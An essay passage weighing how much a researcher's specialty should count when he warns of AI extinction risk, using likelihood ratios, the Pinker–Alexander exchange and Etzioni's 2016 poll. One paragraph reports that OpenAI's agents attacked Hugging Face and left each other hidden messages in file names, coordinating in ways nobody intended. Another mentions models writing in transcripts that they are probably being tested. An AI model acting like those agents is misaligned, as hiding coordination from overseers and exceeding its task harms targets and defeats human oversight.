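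Her estimate would fall below 5% only if the speaker were *less* likely to give a warning when the danger is real than when it isn't. If he would warn 20% of the time when it is real and 40% of the time when it isn't, the ratio is 0.5 and her estimate falls to about 2.6%. Ignorance alone wouldn't cause this, because someone who knows nothing about a subject can't be so consistently wrong about it. Being wrong often isn't enough either. A kitchen smoke alarm usually goes off because of burnt toast, but a fire is still more likely when it is ringing than when it is silent.

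Attention to specialties could properly lower her estimate in one indirect way, if alignment researchers had stayed silent about the danger. They haven't, as the replies from Hubinger and Marks show. But suppose they had, and that they had an 80% chance of speaking up if the danger were real and a 40% chance if it weren't. Their silence would then have a 20% chance in the first case and a 60% chance in the second, a ratio of one third, and her 5% would fall to about 1.7%. The pretraining researcher's job would have nothing to do with the drop.

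The ratio applies to a particular assertion, so one speaker's assertions can have different ratios. A reader might give Coxon's forecast of extinction a ratio of 1.2, but give his report that fear is widespread at the laboratories a ratio of 10 because he worked there. If she started with even odds that the fear is widespread, his report would raise her probability to 91%. Premise 3 implies that a single discount applies to everything "a speaker from outside the field" says.

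Moti Mizrahi argues that an appeal to expert opinion is weak unless the expert's assertion makes the claim significantly more likely to be true, and that research on experts shows it doesn't (summarised in Botting 2018, *Two Types of Arguments from Position to Know*). His first premise amounts to requiring a likelihood ratio well above 1, which is sensible. His second relies on studies in which, as Walton reports, experts were only slightly more accurate than chance. But experts' accuracy varies greatly by subject, so an average across subjects is weak evidence about how well a pretraining researcher can predict the next model's abilities. If Mizrahi were right about AI risk, Coxon's claims would deserve no more weight if he moved to an alignment team.

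### When the speaker gives reasons

So far the reader knows only that somebody made a claim. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007) opens with a case like this. Barry, a famous geologist, and Charles, a fourteen-year-old delinquent, each make a surprising claim about rocks without explaining it. Their listener, Arthur, can judge only the speakers, and he thinks Barry's claim 90% likely and Charles's 10%. Two other people, David and Ernie, then make surprising claims about physics, but they also give arguments that Arthur can judge. David gives a detailed explanation with references, while Ernie's argument needs several leaps of faith.

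Yudkowsky argues that knowing a speaker's arguments makes their authority much less informative, but not the reverse. If we know only that Barry is a famous geologist, we still want to hear his reasons, but once we have heard and fully understood them, we have little left to learn from his fame.

This is because of the order in which things happen. The facts produce evidence, and the expert forms an opinion by looking at the evidence, so the opinion is useful to other people as a sign of what the evidence was like. If a friend phones to tell you that the thermometer in her garden reads 2°C, it matters how good her eyesight is. If she sends you a clear photograph of it, her eyesight no longer matters. In symbols, where C is the claim, E is the evidence and O is the expert's opinion:

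P(C | E and O) = P(C | E)

The equation holds only if the expert's opinion is connected to the truth of the claim entirely through evidence that you have also seen and understood. For example, if you have seen test transcripts in which a model writes that it is probably being tested, you no longer need Coxon's word that models recognise tests.

Often, though, an outsider hasn't seen all the evidence. Someone inside a laboratory may have used models that nobody outside it has. Even after they have explained everything they are allowed to, their opinion still carries some information about what they saw, so their credentials and their opportunity to observe still matter.

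The more serious reply is that outsiders often can't judge the reasons even when they have them all. A reader who knew nothing about the trials of vitamin C could have followed Pauling's case and found no mistake in it, because she wouldn't have known what was missing. Ballantyne similarly argues that advice such as "consider both sides of an issue" is no use to people who don't know what the other side has found. Such a reader may believe she is weighing arguments when she is only choosing the better writer. If she knows that she can't tell a good argument about neural networks from a bad one, it is rational for her to ask where the speaker learned about them.

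But deferring too much to experts is also dangerous. Walton points out that laypeople tend to give experts too much credit because questioning them feels presumptuous. He recommends asking anyway, as a patient should ask her doctor about a treatment she has doubts about. Laypeople can often tell when an expert hasn't answered a question, even if they couldn't fully evaluate the answer.

Publication avoids much of this difficulty, because the reader doesn't have to check the evidence herself. If Coxon published his evidence, alignment researchers, security specialists and people who dislike him could all examine it, and she could look at what they agreed on. She would still be relying on authority, but it would be the authority of the people who checked, so Coxon's own specialty would hardly matter.

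### What the unvested shares show

Coxon left Anthropic two months before he would have received any shares. Someone only pretending to be afraid would have had an obvious reason to wait. According to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, other researchers had resigned over safety before him, particularly from Google, but after years of work and presumably with their stock already vested.

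Giving up the money is good evidence that he means what he says, though it isn't conclusive, because he still has his OpenAI shares and a person can also want attention or a career in advocacy. But it has no bearing on whether AI will kill anybody. Vitamin C manufacturers financed Pauling's campaign against conventional medicine, which is a fair reason to wonder about his motives, but vitamin C would have worked no better against cancer if he had refused their money.

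A speaker's sincerity still affects how much we can learn from them. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that Coxon is sincere or that he is a campaigner who would have given the same warning regardless of the truth. If he is sincere, she uses the figures from before, a 24% chance of a warning if the danger is real and 20% if it isn't. If he is a campaigner, the chance is 100% either way. Averaging the two possibilities gives 62% and 60%, a ratio of about 1.03, which raises her estimate of the danger from 5% to 5.2%. If she then reads about the shares and becomes certain that he is sincere, the ratio rises to 1.2 and her estimate to 5.9%, an increase of less than one percentage point.

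Coxon's sincerity matters far more to what he says about his colleagues. Suppose that, if sincere, he would report widespread fear among them with a probability of 80% if it existed and 8% if it didn't, which gives the ratio of 10 used earlier. A campaigner would report it in either case. If she thinks he is equally likely to be sincere or campaigning, the probabilities average 90% and 54%, and his report raises her confidence that the fear is widespread from 50% to about 63%. If she is sure he is sincere, it rises to 91%.

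The difference comes from how much he was in a position to know. Honesty is valuable in a witness who had a clear view, because dishonesty was the main thing that could have gone wrong. It is worth much less in a forecaster whose forecasts might be no better than anyone else's. People who mention the shares in reply to doubts about Coxon's expertise are therefore answering a different objection. (People who point to his OpenAI shares as a reason to doubt his forecast make the same mistake in reverse, if they mean it as evidence that the forecast is wrong.)

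### A lone warning

Somebody was almost bound to resign, and that is a better reason than Coxon's specialty for not being moved much by his resignation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5,000 people do research at AI companies, and that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of resigning in alarm during some period even if the danger isn't real. People differ in temperament, and a few will become convinced of nearly anything. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them resigns in alarm is 0.999^5000, or about 0.7%, so the chance that at least one does is about 99.3%.

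Now suppose that a real danger would double each person's chance of resigning, to 2 in 1,000. The probability of at least one resignation rises to 99.995%. Dividing this by 99.3% gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.007, which raises a reader's belief in the danger from 5% to 5.03%. The calculation doesn't use the departing researcher's subfield, so the result would be the same if all 5,000 worked on alignment.

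How much Coxon's resignation should change someone's view depends on whether they had picked him out in advance. If danger doubles the chance that he in particular resigns, then his resignation has a likelihood ratio of 2 for a friend who had wondered for a year whether he would ever get frightened enough to leave. Most people, however, had never heard of him until he resigned. If he had stayed and one of the other 4,999 had left in alarm, they would have read about that person instead, so they learned only that at least one of the 5,000 had left in alarm.

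The same reasoning explains why a resignation is stronger evidence if it comes from a small group you were already watching. Suppose 20 people had seen a particular test result. With the same individual chances, the probability that at least one resigns is 2.0% if the danger isn't real and 3.9% if it is. That ratio is nearly 2, which is enough to raise a reader's estimate of the probability that the danger is real from 5% to about 9%.

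We would learn much more from the total number of resignations than from the fact that one occurred. Among the 5,000 researchers, we should expect about five to resign in alarm if the danger is unreal and about ten if it is real. Exactly ten resignations would be about seven times as probable if the danger is real, so seeing ten would raise a 5% estimate that it is real to about 27%. Seeing exactly five would lower the same 5% estimate to about 1%. A reader who knows only that researchers keep quitting over safety can't tell whether to be alarmed or reassured.

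Nobody seems to have published the rate at which AI researchers resign over safety. Mint mentions high-profile departures from Anthropic and OpenAI over disagreements about safety but gives no total, and to calculate a rate we would also need to know how many researchers could have left and over what period. Even then, we would have to guess how many would resign in alarm if there were nothing to be alarmed about. Comparing rates over several years, or between companies whose staff had seen different things, would help.

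The researchers also don't decide independently, although the calculation assumes they do. Friends talk, and a resignation post with more than 100 million views may encourage others who were hesitating. If Coxon's posts prompted nine more people to leave within a month, those ten departures would be much weaker evidence than ten from people who had never heard of one another. Resignations could also cluster because some people who are ready to leave will wait for their shares.

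Disclosed facts avoid most of these problems. Suppose a departing employee publishes an internal test result that is ten times as probable if the danger is real as if it isn't. A reader who thought the danger was 5% likely to be real should move to about 34%. She only needs to know that the document is genuine and what it means, not what the employee worked on, how many colleagues stayed, or whether he wanted attention.

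Coxon has disclosed little of this kind. The companies had already publicly reported the security incidents he mentions, so a reader who took them into account in August shouldn't count them again when he brings them up in September. Hubinger came closest to a disclosure when he wrote that Anthropic has no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence and is "not clearly on track to". His figure of more than 10% is, as Stanciuc points out, a personal estimate and not a measurement. But he would know from his work whether Anthropic has a plan, and Anthropic could prove him wrong by publishing one.

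## What happens when the same test is applied to everyone

Hubinger works on alignment, so he is the kind of speaker to trust under the expertise-relevance argument. Suppose a listener who had put the risk of extinction at 1% has just dismissed Coxon because he worked on pretraining. She accepts the argument in full and decides to take estimates of that risk only from alignment researchers.

She now has to raise her estimate. Hubinger gives more than 10% within a decade, Neel Nanda gives 10% or more, and Geoffrey Irving compares humanity's chance to a coin toss. Shapira reports in *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%* that Alex Turner, who has a doctorate in alignment and resigned from Google DeepMind over its contract with the Pentagon, puts his P(doom) at 25%. (P(doom) is an informal name for someone's probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable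 disaster.) Turner gives that figure even though he thinks technical alignment research is going better than expected. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has worked on the problem for longer than almost anyone, has put the odds at 99.5%. She refused to listen to Coxon, whose posts gave no number, and now has to consider researchers whose lowest figure is about ten times her own estimate.

She could look for a calmer specialist, such as Stephen Casper, who has published research on safeguarding AI systems against harmful behaviour and mentors alignment researchers at MATS. Shapira, in *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*, describes him as relatively unworried about extinction from a rogue superintelligence and more worried about a few companies having extremely powerful AI. But if she picks Casper because his answer is close to hers, she is no longer deferring to the field.

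The worried researchers chose to speak in public, so the typical alignment researcher may be less worried than they are. The existing surveys are small, but they also show that safety researchers are more worried than other AI researchers. A listener who defers to the field could reasonably settle on 5% or 15%, but she would struggle to justify 1%.

She might answer that alignment researchers can't forecast extinction either. That may well be true, but then she has no reason to object that Coxon wasn't one.

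### Whether alignment researchers are biased

The usual response is that alignment researchers don't count because they were frightened before they started or have a stake in frightening others. This kind of criticism spread after Coxon resigned. In *AI #189*, thezvi, whose newsletter is sympathetic to the warnings, says the main strategy of AI safety's opponents in October 2026 was *ad hominem* attacks on anyone associated with the field, with effective altruism as the main target.

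Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* quotes a more careful version of the argument from a New York Times column by the computer scientist Cal Newport. Many people in AI safety come from the rationalist movement, which Yudkowsky founded to help people think more clearly. Newport argues that we shouldn't infer from AI leaders' apocalyptic tone that they have seen evidence we haven't, because rationalists always talk about AI that way.

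He has a point. If someone would have given the same warning in 2015, 2020 and 2026 whatever happened in between, you learn very little about 2026 from hearing it then. The fact that most alignment researchers are worried is also weak evidence of danger, because selection alone could explain it.

The charge that researchers have a stake in warning about AI is separate from the charge of self-selection, and the best answer to the first can strengthen the second. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies to people who think the companies warn of extinction to advertise their products, distract from nearer harms, or get smaller rivals banned. He notes that the latest AI Impacts survey mostly reached academics with no company affiliation, and that over half of them gave the worst outcomes at least a 10% chance. 72% also wanted society to give AI safety research a higher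 priority. The survey shows that many researchers outside the companies are worried. It doesn't establish his claim that unaffiliated experts are "just as concerned" as company staff, because it reached too few people at the frontier companies to compare the two groups.

Alexander also says that the leaders who now give these warnings gave them before they had companies, and in some cases before the industry existed. If so, they didn't invent the danger to raise their share price. But they also can't have learned about it by running AI companies, which is close to Newport's point.

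Neither charge is a good reason to ignore what alignment researchers find. METR investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. According to Singal, METR reported that the agents left one another messages in file names, including one that asked another agent to go ahead if it accepted "permadeath". Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, and METR worked from OpenAI's records, although OpenAI limited what METR could see. A critic who doubts METR's account, suspecting that METR attracts people who already fear AI, can ask for those records.

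Lambert, who thinks extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, accepts that the attack happened but interprets it differently. In Interconnects he writes that the agents seem to have been trying to do their assigned task, using skills nobody knew they had, and he calls this "a huge win". One of his readers replied that obedience isn't enough, because any widely used AI system will eventually get malicious or badly specified instructions. The reader also pointed out that nobody had intended these agents to coordinate. You can decide which of them is right without knowing whether METR's staff were already frightened when they joined.

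If alignment researchers benefit from alarm about AI, their statements against that interest should count for more. Turner's opinion that alignment is going better than expected won't help anyone raise money for alignment research. Casper goes further and wants people to stop researching how to align superintelligent systems with their creators' goals.

### Ignorant outsiders and biased insiders

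Some critics dismiss a warning on two grounds at once. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, points out that Coxon had reportedly worked at Anthropic for only about six weeks, or at most a few months (four, by his own account), which suggests that he hadn't been inside long enough to know much. She then calls apocalyptic announcements a "tried-and-true way to build market hype", which suggests that insiders make them for money. Prospect likewise calls Coxon a junior researcher and says he and Hubinger may be "mere foot soldiers". It concedes that nobody could say this of Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, but argues that the industry has come to believe its own myth about the special genius of the people who build AI.

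Either criticism could be fair to a particular person. But every speaker either works on alignment or doesn't, so a listener who dismisses everyone outside the field as too ignorant and everyone in it as too biased would dismiss every warning, however great the danger. She also couldn't take comfort in researchers' silence, because she would have ignored them if they had spoken.

Josh Marshall, himself critical of the industry, noticed the same habit among AI's critics on the left. In Talking Points Memo, he writes that many of them reflexively said the companies were just trying to scare people. He thinks this may be partly true but fits too comfortably with what they already believed.

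Someone might exempt converts from the rule about bias, since they didn't start out frightened. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is probably the best example. He spent decades making neural networks work better, became publicly alarmed in 2023, and then moved much of his research to safety. He didn't go into AI because he was worried about it, so that can't explain his worry. A critic could still say that he moved into safety because he was worried, which is true, but anyone who had changed their mind for good reasons would do the same.

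The two rules disqualify sceptics just as easily. The table gives the field and main claim of seven people who often appear in this debate. The last column lists what an unfriendly critic could call a stake, but having a stake isn't evidence of insincerity.

| Person | Field | Claim | Works on alignment? | Possible stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Neural networks | Language models won't reach human-level intelligence, and fears of extinction are misplaced | No | Runs a company that is pursuing a different approach |
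| Gary Marcus | Cognitive science | Coxon exaggerates what AI is likely to do soon | No | Is best known for criticising language models |
| Steven Pinker | Cognitive psychology | Doom scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate | No | Has written best-sellers about human progress |
| Nathan Lambert | Training after pretraining, including RLHF | Extinction is too unlikely to discuss, but cyberattacks and biological risks aren't | Arguably | Supports open models, which he fears governments will restrict |
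| Geoffrey Hinton | Neural networks | A chance of extinction above 10% is "not unreasonable" | No | Has become famous for his warnings |
| Yoshua Bengio | Neural networks, then AI safety | Reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority | Yes, since changing fields | Leads a safety nonprofit that needs donors |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Alignment theory | Superintelligence built with anything like current methods would almost certainly kill everyone | Yes | Founded an institute that raises money to prevent this |

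If only alignment researchers count as experts, the test excludes LeCun, Marcus and Pinker, but also Hinton. Lambert is the only sceptic who arguably passes, because he works on RLHF. Safety researchers helped to develop RLHF, but it is now also part of ordinary product training, and people dispute whether work on it counts as alignment research. Lambert is therefore a better specialist to cite against Coxon than Pinker is, but his post contains hardly any argument about extinction. He calls estimating annihilation "useless", yet makes an estimate himself when he says its probability is too low to be worth discussing.

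People often ask only whether their opponents have a stake in the question. According to Singal, Newport contrasted the rationalists with calmer voices, including Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia. Singal replies that Huang has more reason than anyone to oppose a panic about AI. (Singal discloses that he donates to effective altruist causes and knows some of the people he is defending.) Newport may be right that rationalists are too quick to expect catastrophe. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he blames the "eccentric way" a few companies pursue AI, which is at least an argument about what those companies do.

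### Pinker and Alexander

The best-known argument between a sceptic and a worrier in the autumn of 2026 involved two people who don't work on AI. Pinker is a psychologist at Harvard, and Scott Alexander is a psychiatrist who writes a popular blog. Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate in September. Shapira records in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright* that Pinker declined to take part in what he called a "spectator sport". Pinker instead wrote out his reasons for doubting doom.

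Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, accepts that AI is dangerous but thinks doomerism may be counterproductive. The fullest summary is a Chinese news report, IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*. Pinker worries about bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without proper restraints, and he recommends careful safety engineering, independent oversight and human control. He admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become and didn't expect companies to release products so recklessly.

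Pinker's arguments don't depend on his being a psychologist, and Alexander mostly answers with reasons too. Pinker denies that intelligence is a single quantity that can simply keep growing. Alexander, a psychiatrist, replies that people who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others. Psychologists call this pattern *g*, and Pinker has written about it himself. Alexander also cites research, which readers can look up, that found something similar in primates and birds. He adds that the AI models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training for these skills.

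Alexander also reviews Pinker's record. In 2022 Marcus had noticed that language models failed at questions such as how many trophies are on a table if you put down two and then add another. Alexander expected larger models to stop making such mistakes, and they did. *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's account of the 2022 email exchanges, describes Pinker and Marcus as more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, and Aaronson and Alexander as more impressed by its abilities. In 2023 Pinker doubted that the technology would "improve exponentially".

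These are fair reasons to give less weight to Pinker's views on what the next model will be able to do. They are much weaker reasons to discount his views on whether a very capable system would try to take control, a question that nobody's track record has settled.

The exchange included personal attacks. Alexander calls Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and says it would be satisfying to watch him squirm on a stage. Alexander had given better advice in an older essay, which Stafforini reproduces in *Steven Pinker*, a page of quotations. There he told readers who had "lost all respect" for Pinker over AI that respect was beside the point, and that they should treat him as a black box that produces arguments, keep the good ones and throw away the rest.

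Both sides had also used specialties against each other in earlier years. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), Pinker complained that discussions of the threat were "unmoored" from evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology, "real AI", sociology and the history of technology. The list includes his own field but not alignment. He also remarked that the people who worry about AI overlap with the rationalist and effective altruist communities. But he also objected that they build long chains of abstract reasoning and add one dubious assumption after another, an objection that would apply equally to a sociologist who reasoned that way.

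Worriers complained that Pinker didn't know the alignment literature. Some commenters on the Alignment Forum copy of *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* were sad to see him argue about AI for years without showing any familiarity with ideas such as instrumental convergence. The missing knowledge matters here because it leaves a gap in his argument. Pinker says there is no reason to expect an intelligent tool to develop a lust for domination, but instrumental convergence would give even a system with no such lust a reason to seek power. A critic can raise this objection, and Pinker can answer it, without anyone settling whether he is qualified.

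Pinker (2026) returned to the subject in late November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a commentary written in Rand's voice, quotes him dismissing estimates like Alexander's as "moods with decimal points". (Robbins gives Alexander's estimate as 25–30%, while IT之家 reports that he put it at 20% in June.) If this is a good objection, it applies to everyone's estimate, including a superforecaster's 0.38% and Lambert's unquantified "so low it isn't worth discussing". Robbins also thinks Pinker and Alexander agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it.

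### The 2016 poll of AI's real experts

Ten years earlier, the leading sceptic Oren Etzioni had appealed to expertise in a way that would have favoured people like Coxon. In September 2016 Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, published *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI Is a Threat to Humanity* in MIT Technology Review. He was responding to Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* drew on surveys Bostrom had run with Vincent Müller. Etzioni objected that the surveys included groups such as the members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence.

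To find out what leading AI researchers thought, Etzioni worked with the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) to ask 193 of its fellows when we would achieve superintelligence as Bostrom defined it. Eighty of them (41%) answered.

| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
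| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni combined the last two answers and concluded that, for 92.5% of the fellows, superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon".

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, replied in the same magazine that November. Russell, an AAAI fellow, had answered the poll and thought Etzioni had misconstrued his answer. Dafoe and Russell argued that Bostrom's case had never depended on superintelligence being close, and that Etzioni's results were consistent with Bostrom's. Müller and Bostrom's typical respondent had expected human-level AI by around 2040 to 2050 and superintelligence within 30 years after that, so in 2016 would probably have chosen "more than 25 years". Dafoe and Russell also pointed out that Müller and Bostrom had asked whether the effects would be bad. More than half of Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave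 at least a 15% chance that the effects would be bad on balance or extremely bad.

Dafoe and Russell were right about what the poll could show. Etzioni asked when superintelligence would arrive, but his title was about whether it would be a threat. A fellow who expected it in 30 years and thought it would then kill everyone would be among the 54. Only the 20 who chose "never" gave an answer that rules out the danger.

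AAAI had elected the fellows for their contributions to AI in general, and few of them worked on controlling superintelligence. In 2016, the people "who should really know", as the magazine put it, were the ones who built AI, and the outsider was a philosopher who had spent years thinking about the danger. Someone who dismisses Coxon for having built AI instead of studying the danger is applying the opposite standard. Hinton was one of the 44 fellows who let Etzioni give their names. If he was a real expert in 2016, his later worry can't have changed that.

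### A discount that doesn't depend on the answer

A listener can still fairly consider specialty when discounting a speaker's view, as long as she decides how much the speaker's background counts on a particular claim before she knows what the speaker thinks.

Suppose a reader hears that a researcher with three years of pretraining experience and one interpretability paper has estimated the chance that developers could control a superintelligence. Her own estimate is 50%. Before learning his figure, she decides to move a fifth of the way towards it. If he said 5%, she moves to 41%, and if he said 95%, she moves to 59%. She might move halfway towards his opinion on what next year's models will be able to do, and not at all towards his opinion on how quickly an engineered virus would spread.

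How much weight an expert's view deserves should depend on the claim, even for the most eminent researchers. Hinton knows as much as anyone about how neural networks learn. He also suspects that today's AI is conscious, and Prospect reports that very few cognitive scientists agree. A reader can trust him on networks and give his view on consciousness much less weight. The same applies to LeCun, who is very well placed to judge what language models can learn but has no special knowledge of how governments would respond to a dangerous model.

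People usually hear a claim before they learn about the speaker. They can then imagine someone with the same career holding the opposite opinion. If Coxon had left Anthropic after four months to announce that extinction was impossible, would the people who now call him too junior have objected? Some of his supporters would have objected, and they should ask themselves why they think four months is long enough now.

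Equal discounts won't always have equal effects, because extinction requires several things to go wrong. In the invented estimate used earlier, the chances of four steps multiply to about 5%, and the least likely step is a physical way to kill everyone (30%). A specialist who proved any one step impossible would reduce the total to zero, while one who proved a step certain would raise it to 17% at most, and only if it was the physical step. If LeCun persuaded the listener that the chance of very capable systems within ten years was 10% instead of 60%, the total would fall to about 0.8%.

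So a sceptic with narrow expertise can sometimes fairly change the overall risk estimate more than a worrier with equally narrow expertise. But the sceptic has to rule out every way that a step in the argument could happen. A virologist who rules out an engineered plague hasn't ruled out every physical route, and LeCun would have to show that no other kind of AI will reach the required capability in time, even though his own company is trying to build one that can.
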